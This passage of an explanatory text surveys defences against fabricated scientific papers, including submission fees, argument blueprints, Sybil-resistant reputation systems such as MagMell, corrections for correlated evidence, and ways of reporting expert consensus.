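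A small fee can deter people who submit hundreds of papers hoping to profit from a few. If junk papers earn their author an average of $5 each, a $10 fee makes them unprofitable. The fee would hardly matter to a well-funded laboratory, but it might matter to a researcher in a poor country who has to pay personally and may not have a card that works for foreign payments. A preprint server could waive the fee for such researchers, but it would then have to check who qualifies, and forgers would also apply for waivers.

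A refundable deposit would separate good papers from bad ones better than a fee. Suppose a server takes $100 and returns it if moderators accept the paper. An honest author with a 95% chance of acceptance expects to lose $5, while somebody submitting junk with a 20% chance expects to lose $80. But a forger whose invented trial looks convincing would also get the money back, and honest authors would still have to pay $100 in advance. They would lose it if their papers were rejected by mistake, which would be hardest on those with the least money.

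### Making papers cheaper to check

Ma proposes making papers easier to check rather than harder to submit. Anyone verifying a paper has to work out from its prose what it claims, what evidence supports each claim and what the authors assumed, and every reviewer repeats this work. Ma would have the author record this structure once, in a "blueprint" published alongside the paper.

A blueprint is a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Each point has a type, such as claim, evidence or assumption, and each link marks a relation, such as "supports" or "contradicts". In the blood-pressure trial, one point might be the claim that the drug lowers pressure. One link would connect it to the table of readings from the 60 patients, and another to the assumption that they took their pills. A reviewer who doubts the assumption can attach a "risk" to it. The author must then either answer the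 risk or revise the claim's status.

Ma's prototype also has about a dozen automatic checks. One warns if an author has marked a claim as supported without linking any evidence to it. The idea comes from mathematics, where a similar tool lets many people work on separate parts of a long proof while software verifies each part. No software can verify claims this way outside mathematics, so a reviewer still has to decide whether the linked evidence supports the claim.

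This saves time only if enough people check the paper. If the blueprint takes an author five hours and saves each reviewer two, the paper needs at least three reviewers for a net saving. Ma acknowledges that nobody has properly tested the saving, and that journals might demand more from authors without reducing reviewers' work. The extra hours would be hardest on researchers without assistants. Interpretive research, such as ethnography, may not fit the format at all.

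Ma expects AI agents to take over much of the work of building blueprints. That would ease the burden on honest authors and forgers alike, so a blueprint can't serve as proof of effort. Ma concedes that a plausible blueprint is as easy to fabricate as a plausible paper, but argues that inconsistencies become easier to find when every claim has to point to its evidence. For an invented trial, this helps if the links lead to something a sceptical reader can check, such as a hospital's records, rather than to a table in the same paper, which proves nothing about the patients.

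## Reputation systems that resist fake identities

A moderator who checks one manuscript at a time can easily miss a forger who submits under 50 different names. Reputation systems instead score authors, journals or papers by who cites, reviews or recommends them, as a search engine does when it lists highly cited papers first. But a forger can also create fake identities to do the citing, reviewing and recommending.

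In a Sybil attack, one person gains influence over a system by creating many false identities that appear independent. The term comes from work on computer networks, which often give the same job to several machines so that one machine returning false results can't corrupt the outcome. This protection fails if one person controls all the machines. Readers similarly trust a finding more when several papers support it, but ten papers from one paper mill are hardly better evidence than one.

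### One forger, many names

In science, the false identity can be an author, like the invented researcher behind the bixonimania papers. It can be a reviewer, if an author suggests one to a journal and supplies an email address that the author controls. It can also be a journal, if one business runs several that cite one another. A fake paper can serve as a false identity too, because its reference list adds to the citation counts of other papers, and it is the easiest kind to make.

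Emilio Delgado López-Cózar and two colleagues showed that Google Scholar's citation counts could be manipulated, in an experiment published in 2014. They wrote six fake papers under an invented researcher's name, citing all of their own research group's publications, and posted the papers on a university website. Google Scholar indexed the fakes and added the citations to the group members' profiles. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) gives such manipulation as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

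Other people sell citations. In a later sting, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi paid $300 for 50 citations to a fictional scientist.

### Why fake identities are hard to exclude

A system could try to ensure that every name belongs to a different person. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large network without a central authority to vouch for people. Without one, members can test newcomers themselves or rely on the word of members they have already accepted.

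A test can prove that two strangers are different people only if one person couldn't pass it for both. If an attacker has 100 times the resources of the weakest honest member, any test that this member can pass lets the attacker pose as 100 people. Unless everyone takes the test at the same time, the attacker can also reuse the same resources to pass it under one name after another, without limit. If the test is to write a competent paper, a forger with a language model can write hundreds in sequence, while an honest researcher may need months for one.

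Recommendations have a similar problem. If two are enough for admission, an attacker who gets two fake identities admitted can have them recommend any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members and a requirement of five recommendations, the attacker can use a different name with each group of five and get 20 names accepted.

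Attacks that use fake identities fail only if everyone has nearly equal resources, the system tests all identities at once, and the required number of recommendations exceeds the number of dishonest members. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system.

Many systems therefore rely on an authority without calling it one. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software behind Tournesol, a website where people jointly rate YouTube videos. The software automatically trusts users with email addresses from certain domains. A World Health Organization address would qualify, but one from a free email service would not, because anybody can open several accounts there. Somebody still has to ensure that each person gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for this.

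Even a perfect identity check would leave most of the paper-mill business intact, because the customers are real people.

### Newcomers pay for other people's fakes

If a system can't exclude fake identities, its members can treat every new name with suspicion. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used a simple game to show that members have little choice but to do so. Players meet at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the other player loses one. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

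If members treated newcomers well, a player could cheat, change names and start again with a clean record. Members can prevent this by having an established player cheat each newcomer once, as a form of dues, so that the newcomer loses a point instead of gaining one. Changing names then leaves a player two points worse off, while cheating a cooperator gains only one point more than cooperating, so cheating and changing names isn't worthwhile for anyone likely to stay for another round.

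Distrusting newcomers until they prove themselves is hard on honest ones, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do substantially better if a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes. arXiv's endorsement rule is a mild form of this distrust. An entry fee would let members trust newcomers immediately, but it would exclude people who can't afford it.

Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An authority gives each person a single pseudonym for each community, and encryption keeps it separate from the person's real name. A journal could use these identifiers to keep reviewers anonymous while preventing one person from reviewing the same paper twice, but it would still need an authority that could tell people apart.

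### Why trust needs a starting point

Another approach is to ignore who people are and look only at the pattern of links between them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that this can't resist fake identities if the score is symmetric, meaning that it would stay the same if everyone in the network swapped names. Citation counts are symmetric, and so is the basic version of PageRank, Google's original method, which gives a web page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it.

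To see why, suppose a forger copies the whole network, with one fake researcher for every real one and the same citations among the fakes. The leading fake then has the same position in the copy as the leading researcher has in the original, so a symmetric score must rate them equally. Lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, give the stronger result that no symmetric ranking is completely safe even from an attacker who can add only one fake.

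An asymmetric score can be safe because it starts from people whom somebody has checked, known as trusted seeds. PathRank, for example, ranks people by the shortest chain of links from a seed. Fakes can't shorten the forger's own chain, because they add no links from honest people beyond those the forger already has. The forger could break the chains of people further from the seed, but those people already rank lower. How well the system works therefore depends on the choice of seeds.

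### Passing trust through a small network

Most practical systems use more of the network than the shortest chain. In a small example, A, B, C and D are honest researchers, and X, Y and Z are fakes. A cites B and C. B cites A and C. C cites A and D. D cites A, B, C and, by mistake, X. Each fake cites only the other two. A, C and X each have three citations, so a simple count ranks X joint first.

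Now suppose somebody has checked A and gives A 32 points of trust. At each step, everyone divides all their points equally among the people they cite.

| Step | A | B | C | D | X, Y and Z together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 3 |

After four steps, the fakes have one point each and the honest researchers average just over seven. If the forger adds 1,000 more fakes that all cite X, X has 1,003 citations, but the fakes still have three points in total. Citing one another doesn't raise that total, because all their trust has to come through D's one mistaken citation. Fakes also gain nothing by citing A, because trust passes from the person citing to the person cited.

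The fakes never cite anyone outside their group, so they keep whatever trust they receive. Their share grows with each step and would reach half of all the trust after about 18. A system can limit this by stopping early or by returning some of the trust to the seeds at every step. If a fifth goes back to A each time, the fakes' share settles at just under 10%. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) also makes trust decay as it spreads, to limit the benefit of a Sybil attack rather than prevent the attack.

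### When honest authors cite fakes

EigenTrust, SybilRank and Advogato are three well-known systems of this kind. EigenTrust was designed for networks where people exchange files directly, SybilRank to find fake accounts on social networks, and Advogato for an online community of programmers.

| System | How trust spreads | What limits the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | Members pass trust on repeatedly until the scores settle | Some trust always returns to the seeds |
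| SybilRank | Trust takes a few steps from the seeds, and the score is adjusted for each account's number of links | The walk stops before much trust reaches the fakes |
| Advogato | Trust flows from a seed through members who can each pass on only a limited amount | The flow into the fakes limits how many the system accepts |

Advogato limits how many fakes a member's mistakes can admit. Suppose each accepted member uses up one unit and D receives five. D needs one to be accepted and can pass on the other four, so D's mistakes can admit at most four fakes, even if the forger has created a million.

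All three systems work best when honest people rarely link to fakes. If C also cites X by mistake in the small network, and a fifth of the trust still returns to A at each step, the fakes' share rises from 10% to 31%. C's mistake does more damage than D's because C has more trust to pass on and divides it among fewer people.

A real author cites far more than three people, so one mistaken citation passes on much less trust, but millions of authors can make mistakes. A citation is also easier to get than a personal recommendation, because authors copy references from other papers, accept a chatbot's suggestions, or cite a paper in order to criticise it. If paper mills can buy citations in genuine journals, they can also buy links from trusted authors. Prost cites research showing that attacks at the edge of a network, where honest members have few connections, can defeat methods like SybilRank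 too.

Hoang and colleagues object that EigenTrust and its variants don't guarantee a limit on the damage one member can do. Their own method caps everyone's trust at 1 and passes on 80% of it at each step. It also treats every member as recommending an imaginary account with the weight of five ordinary recommendations, which absorbs trust that would otherwise go to the accounts the member recommends. A fully trusted member who recommends one fake and nobody else therefore gives it 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. If that fake and others recommend one another, their combined trust can't exceed about 0.67, however many there are. Even if the member recommends any number of fakes, the total effect is at most four times the member's own trust. This limit is useful against one careless author, but the damage adds up if there are many.

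### Ranking by the weakest signal

Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, points out that many reputation systems are protected only by keeping their methods secret, avoiding high-stakes uses, or relying on other information to identify malicious users. Scientific careers are high-stakes, so secrecy would be a weak defence. Prost, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, assumes that forgers know all the rules. Prost has specified, but not built, MagMell, a reputation system for a network on which researchers publish papers before readers assess them.

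MagMell ranks an author by the weakest of several signals, so an author who scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.1 rather than the average of 0.6. A forger therefore gains nothing by raising one signal while another stays low. Prost compares this to combination treatment for HIV, in which a virus that resists one drug is still suppressed by the others.

The main signal is how much recognition an author's papers receive from trusted researchers. The other signals matter only when they look abnormal, and Prost chose them so that cheating on one signal tends to make another look abnormal. Publishing hundreds of generated papers may bring a little extra recognition, but it lowers the share of the author's papers that trusted researchers have cited. Endorsements from fake accounts also add recognition but lower the typical trust score of the author's endorsers. Colleagues who endorse one another have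 ordinary trust scores, but too much of their recognition is mutual and comes from within their own field.

Prost proves that, in a simplified linear model, either some mix of cheating raises every signal by more than it costs, so the gain grows with the amount of cheating, or the gain can't exceed the gap between the cheat's strongest and weakest honest signals. Which case applies depends on the signals and the cost of cheating, and Prost doesn't claim to have shown that MagMell falls into the second.

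Prost then simulated attacks on three kinds of author. The table shows how their ranks changed in percentage points, so a fall from the 60th to the 45th percentile counts as −15.

| Attack | Scoring rule | Established author of average quality | Newcomer with one strong paper | Author in a narrow field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 generated papers | Weakest signal | +0.8 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| 20 generated papers | Weakest signal | −14.7 | −51.4 | −14.8 |
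| 20 fake endorsements | Weakest signal | −49.6 | −60.0 | −40.5 |
| 20 fake endorsements | Average | +0.5 | +14.6 | +8.5 |
| 400 fake endorsements | Average | +15.8 | +42.0 | +29.7 |

Under the weakest-signal rule, every simulated attack with at least 20 papers or endorsements lowered the author's score by 15 to 62 points. Under averaging, fake endorsements raised the scores of all three authors.

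Floods of five papers still brought small gains, because MagMell has to tolerate a few ignored papers from honest authors. Somebody with 20 accounts could therefore post 100 generated papers, five from each. Prost acknowledges that limits on each identity work only if identities are hard to obtain, which is also true of arXiv's monthly limit. In MagMell, an established member would usually have to vouch for each new account and would lose reputation if the account turned out to be fake.

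All the data are synthetic, and some of the assumptions favour the defence. The fake endorsers have trust scores between 0 and 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 for ordinary researchers, so the simulation assumes that trust propagation has already identified them fairly well. Each generated paper receives an average of only 0.1 recognitions. If honest authors cited such papers more often, a flood of them would be harder to detect. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Prost has not yet tested forgers who adapt. On the other hand, the table doesn't deduct the cost of an attack, so small gains might not be worth pursuing.

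The large penalties could also let people harm rivals in a new way. If 20 endorsements from fake accounts lower an author's rank by 50 points, a competitor could use fake accounts to endorse an honest author. MagMell would refer a loss that large to human examiners, who could reverse it, but they would have to work out who was behind the endorsements.

### What the protection costs honest researchers

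Rankings that resist spam better tend to be less accurate. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) study this trade-off for rankings like PageRank in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*. In Prost's main simulation, the correlation between honest authors' rank and the true quality of their work was 0.51 under the weakest-signal rule and 0.62 under the average (1 would be a perfect match). The weakest-signal rule ignores useful information in the other signals.

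The geometric mean, a compromise that multiplies the signals together and takes a root, may work better. It reached 0.57, and every attack in the simulation lowered the attacker's rank under it too. Prost therefore doesn't claim that the weakest-signal rule is the best choice.

About 5% of honest authors lost at least 10 points because a signal wrongly looked abnormal. In a more varied population, this happened to 9.5% of authors with unusual but legitimate habits, such as reading very fast, compared with 3.5% of the rest. Friedman and Resnick's problem also reappears, because a new account starts at about the 27th percentile and 23% of honest authors would rank higher if they started again under new names. Lowering the starting rank would reduce that share but put real newcomers at a greater disadvantage.

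MagMell is weakest at rewarding people who expose bad papers. A researcher who endorses or criticises a paper stakes some reputation, then gains or loses reputation depending on how much recognition independent readers later give the paper. In a separate simulation, 98% of honest criticisms never reached a result, compared with 51% of honest endorsements. Criticised papers averaged only 1.4 independent reads by the time of settlement, while endorsed papers averaged 79. Removing the effect of criticism on a paper's visibility made almost no difference, because few people were reading these papers anyway.

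In one simulation, Prost made everyone spend 15% of their reading on criticised papers. The share of criticisms left unsettled fell only to 81%, and the correlation between rank and quality dropped from 0.85 to 0.73. Prost suggests settling criticisms through replication attempts or panels of randomly chosen researchers instead, but has tested neither.

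## Estimating consensus from independent evidence

A reader who knows which authors to trust still has to combine the evidence from their papers. If 50 of those papers analyse the same patients, together they provide little more evidence than one would. Statisticians have methods for estimating how much independent support a claim has, which matters more than how many papers support it.

### The effective number of papers

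The simplest method converts a group of related papers into an effective number, meaning the number of fully independent papers that would carry as much information. For n papers it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between the papers' errors. If r is 0, an error in one paper gives no reason to expect an error in the next, and ten papers count as ten. If r is 1, all the papers are wrong in the same way and by the same amount, and ten count as one. If r is 0.5, ten count as 1.8.

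Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The formula for that number comes from survey sampling, and Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, derives it for several readers of one flawed document. Each reader's report contains the document's error, which all the reports share, plus the reader's own mistakes. Suppose the shared error has a variance (its average squared size) of 9 and each reader's own error has a variance of 1. The correlation between reports is the shared part of the total variance, 9/10. Averaging 94 reports nearly eliminates the readers' own mistakes but doesn't reduce the document's error, so the variance falls only from 10 to 9.01. The 94 reports are therefore equivalent to 10/9.01, or about 1.1, independent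 ones.

Ignoring the correlation between pieces of evidence makes people far too confident. Bara had a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue, then combined the estimates into ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 94% of the time when based on one reading of a memo, but only 26% of the time when based on 32 readings of the same memo treated as independent. Correcting for the shared memo kept the rate at 85% or above, and also correcting for the model's habit of repeating its own mistakes brought it back to about 95%.

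The same correction works when a forger adds 94 fabricated opposing papers to the literature of 97 supporting and 3 opposing papers. Counting every paper equally gives 50% support. If the fabricated papers share a source and r is 0.9, they count as about 1.1 papers, and support is 97 / (97 + 3 + 1.1), or about 96%.

| Correlation among the 94 fabricated papers | Effective number | Measured support |
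|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 49 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 96% |

An analyst doesn't need a precise value of r, because using 0.5 instead of 0.9 changes the result by less than a point. Failing to notice that the papers belong together changes it by 46 points.

The forger gains little from writing more papers, because the effective number of papers can't exceed 1/r. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same ceiling for groups of experts. At r = 0.1 the ceiling is ten, so even a million fakes would leave support at 88%. The forger does better by making the papers look unrelated. If the analyst mistakes them for the work of ten separate teams, with r = 0.9 within each team, they count as 11 papers and support falls to 87%.

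The figure of 96% also assumes that the 97 genuine supporting papers are independent of one another, which is rarely true. If 20 research groups wrote about five each, and r is 0.5 within a group, the 97 count as 33 independent papers and support is 89%. If all 97 analysed one public dataset, r might be 0.9 for them too. They would then count as 1.1 papers and support would be 21%, because the three independent opponents would outweigh them. The same grouping rules have to apply to both sides, because someone who applies this correction only to the papers they dislike can get almost any answer.

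The formula is exact only if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair of papers is equally correlated. For three yes-or-no reports that agree, with r = 0.3, it gives 1.88. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates an exact value of 1.70 for its model of such reports.

### Estimating the correlation

Papers that reach the same conclusion may still be independent. If 97 teams each treat their own patients and correctly find that a drug works, they agree because the drug works. Bara gives an example with two sources that are each right 70% of the time, on a question where yes and no are initially equally likely. If both independently answer yes, the probability that they are right is 84%. If the second copied the first, it is still 70%. The reports look the same in both cases, so an analyst has to find out where they came from to know which probability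 applies.

Shared data are the clearest sign that two papers are not independent. Papers on the same trial often give the same registration number, and Cochrane instructs its reviewers to link all the reports of one study. Language models need similar instructions. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on claims about three treatments, including a migraine drug. When they asked which of two further papers came from a new trial, the model was right all 30 times. In a separate test, when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper on the original trial as independent support all 15 times. In two later cases, an instruction to combine papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none. Five cases are too few to estimate a general error rate, but they show that a model can recognise a shared source and still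 count it twice.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models heavily discount exact repeats, although other tests have found a strong bias towards repeated text. A paper mill's reworded variants would be harder for models to discount than exact copies.

Shared wording is a less reliable sign of a common source than shared data. Bara had software sort sets of four reports into groups by how similar their explanations were. Varying the wording of the explanations changed the average number of groups by 1.4, but whether the reports came from one document or four changed it by only 0.04. A forger can therefore evade such software by varying the text, while honest authors who use standard phrases are grouped together.

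Shared authors and funders are even weaker evidence, since one laboratory can run two good studies on different patients. Shared methods can matter even when everybody is honest. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) found that 24 climate models were equivalent to far fewer than 24 independent ones. Research groups borrow ideas and even code from one another, so their models can have the same faults.

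An analyst can estimate r by counting how often sources are wrong together on questions with known answers. Kohli (2026) did this for nine language models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. If nine chatbots give the same answer about what experts think, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent sources.

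A panel's variety matters more than its size. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that adding five open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes.

An analyst could measure r for papers in a similar way. Large trials have settled many medical questions, so one could check how often earlier papers with the same funder or dataset were wrong in the same direction. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes a method close to this, which groups sources by author or document history and estimates r from cases set aside for the purpose, but does not test it. An r estimated from honest papers might also be far too low for papers from a new paper mill.

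Counting each source once avoids the estimate but can discard useful evidence. Shao and colleagues told language models to count this way and compared their answers with the mathematically correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, but their answers got worse when three reports from a source had independent errors, because they ignored two of the three useful reports. The instruction did improve the answers of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports were exact copies.

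Authors will also have a reason to hide their connections if independent papers count for more. Records can prove that two papers share a source, but papers without such records may still share one. Where the links are unclear, it is safer to give a range, such as 87% to 96%, than to pick one value of r.

### When most papers are fabricated

If a forger hides every link, an analyst might try an average that resists extreme values. In a hypothetical set of 100 trials of a blood-pressure drug, 40 genuine trials show a reduction of about 1 mmHg and 60 fabricated ones show about 8. The mean is 5.2 and the median is close to 8. Discarding the highest and lowest fifth of the results raises the mean to 5.7, further from the genuine result, because the lowest fifth are all genuine.

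No other way of averaging the results can solve this. The same 100 results could arise if the drug really lowered blood pressure by 8 mmHg, 60 honest trials found this, and a forger added 40 showing a reduction of 1 mmHg. Any rule that uses only the results must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. A median can be reliable only while fabricated papers are a minority.

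*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) presents an algorithm that avoids the problem by returning a short list of candidates instead of a single answer, with at least one candidate close to the truth. Fakes that resemble the genuine data can shift the estimate only slightly, and fakes that differ a lot form a separate cluster. If a share α of the data is genuine, only about 1/α clusters of that size can fit in the data, so the list can stay short. In the drug example, α is 0.4 and the candidates are 1 and 8.

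A small verified sample can then be used to choose among the candidates. The number of verified items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 4 candidates to 16 only about doubles it. Suppose inspectors confirm from hospital records that one of the 100 trials really treated its patients. If that trial's standard error is 2 mmHg, its result would be closer to the wrong candidate about 4% of the time. The average of two such confirmed trials would be closer to the wrong candidate less than 1% of the time.

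This works only if the confirmed trials are typical of the genuine ones. Inspectors should choose which trials to check at random, since a forger would volunteer a carefully prepared one. The mathematical guarantees also assume plenty of data with a regular spread, but a typical meta-analysis has far fewer than 100 trials. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) proved in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that, for bell-curve data, an algorithm can make the best candidate as accurate as one likes, but only with a longer list. By their formula, halving the permitted error could lengthen the list from ten candidates to 10,000.

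Random checks can also correct a simple count without an estimate of r. Suppose inspectors check 20 of the opposing papers in the literature with 97 papers on each side, and find all 20 fabricated. They could then be 95% confident that at most 12 of the 97 opposing papers were genuine. If all the supporting papers are genuine, they make up at least 97 / 109, or 89%, of the genuine papers. The supporting papers would need their own check.

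*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about panels of AI agents. If the agents share a blind spot, no statistic calculated from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one. That requires judgements from outside the panel.

### Sources that don't depend on paper counts

Asking scientists directly, or repeating their experiments, avoids the count altogether. Each alternative has its own costs and weaknesses.

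| Source | Cost | Speed | How somebody could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of verified experts | Low, mostly staff time | Weeks to months | Influence who qualifies, or organise one side to reply |
| Assessment body | High, up to hundreds of experts | Often years | Influence appointments, or plant papers in the evidence |
| Replication | Often as high as the original study | Months to years | Choose which studies to repeat, or fabricate the repeat |
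| "Surprisingly popular" answer | One more question in a survey | Weeks to months | Recruit a few respondents who coordinate their answers |

Researchers surveying specialists should confirm through employers that respondents exist and work in the field. If publishing a paper is enough to qualify, a paper mill's customers qualify too. Low response rates can also bias the results. Suppose 1,000 specialists receive a survey, 140 reply and 126 of those (90%) agree with a claim. If dissenters were twice as likely to reply as those who agree, true agreement is about 95%. If they were half as likely, it is about 82%, so most specialists agree in either case. Fabricated papers can still affect the results indirectly by misleading the specialists who respond.

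Assessment bodies read the evidence and argue about it before giving a verdict. The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 publications. Governments also approve the summary line by line, which gives them some influence over the wording. Such assessments are far too slow and expensive for most questions. Expert-run databases, such as those that supplied the test claims for Ai and colleagues, are a cheaper option for narrow questions.

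Replication is the only one of these that produces new evidence about the claim itself. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers, but after eight years it had completed 50 from 23 papers, partly because the original papers described their methods in too little detail. That is too slow to repeat a whole literature, but replicating a few randomly chosen experiments can provide the verified sample used to choose among candidate answers. The replications should come from laboratories that outsiders can visit, because a forger can invent a replication as easily as an original study.

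Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy described the "surprisingly popular" method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. If 65% answer yes but the average prediction is 75%, "no" is more common than predicted, so the method correctly picks it.

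This method can find the right answer when only a well-informed minority knows it and a vote would miss it, but a few dishonest respondents can change the result. Suppose 81 of 90 honest experts (90%) correctly say that a drug works, and the experts predict, on average, that 85% will say so. The method picks yes because yes is more common than predicted. If ten more people answer no and predict that everybody will say yes, the share answering yes drops to 81% while the average prediction rises to 86.5%, so the method switches to no. A majority vote would still have picked yes. Prost notes that the Bayesian truth serum, a related scoring method, assumes that raters don't collude.

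### Sound minority views

All these methods let somebody decide whose work counts, and the experts that person trusts can be wrong. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while most specialists blamed stress and acid. A system that spread trust outwards from the leading ulcer specialists at the time would probably have ranked Marshall and Warren's papers near the bottom. In 1994, a US government panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers caused by the bacterium, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

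Consensus estimation measures expert opinion, which is usually a good guide to the truth but can be wrong. An accurate report of expert opinion in 1983 would still have named stress and acid as the causes of ulcers. The greater danger is that the estimate prolongs the error. If search tools rank an unpopular view low, fewer people read it, test it or cite it, and the low citation count then justifies the low rank. Prost cites research showing that highly novel papers tend to gain recognition late and are cited more outside their own field than within it, so a score based on recent citations underrates them. Cheng and colleagues, who measured support for theories of superconductivity, also warn that a theory with few papers behind it isn't necessarily wrong.

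One remedy is to run the calculation from several sets of trusted people and publish each result. For ulcers, one set might have been stomach specialists and another bacteriologists. If the results agree, the choice of people hardly matters, and if they differ, readers learn that the question is more open than one score suggests. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, similarly favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. But each additional set gives a forger another target, and a forger who captured one could make a settled question look disputed.

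A system can also weight papers by evidence that others can check, whoever wrote them. Marshall and Warren had little status, but other doctors could look for the bacterium in their own patients and see whether antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning. Weighting papers this way seems to be the best protection for an outsider with a good case. But it favours researchers who have the resources to keep careful records, and some fields have little that an inspector could check.

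Finally, a system can report dissent separately instead of averaging it with the majority view. In the literature with 94 fakes, it would describe the three genuine opposing papers and their arguments, and note that the other 94 count as about one more independent paper. Grouping papers by source can also help a real minority. If the majority's 97 papers all depend on one dataset or one questionable assumption, their effective number shows how little independent support the majority has.

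### A sample answer

A language model that reports a consensus should give its direction and strength, the evidence behind it, and the reasons for doubt. A bare "most cardiologists agree" leaves out the last two. For an imaginary blood-pressure drug with the 194 papers described above, a good answer might read:

> Specialists broadly agree that this drug lowers blood pressure. About 96% of the independent evidence supports that view, or 89% on more cautious assumptions. The 194 papers split evenly, but 94 of the 97 opposing papers appear to share patient data and probably have a single source, so they count as roughly one paper. Inspectors compared 20 randomly chosen opposing papers with hospital records and found that all 20 were fabricated. In a survey, 126 of 140 specialists agreed that the drug works, although most of those invited did not reply. Three apparently genuine trials, all in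 patients over 80, found no benefit, so the drug may not work at that age. Nobody has yet checked the supporting papers against hospital records, and doing so could lower the estimate.
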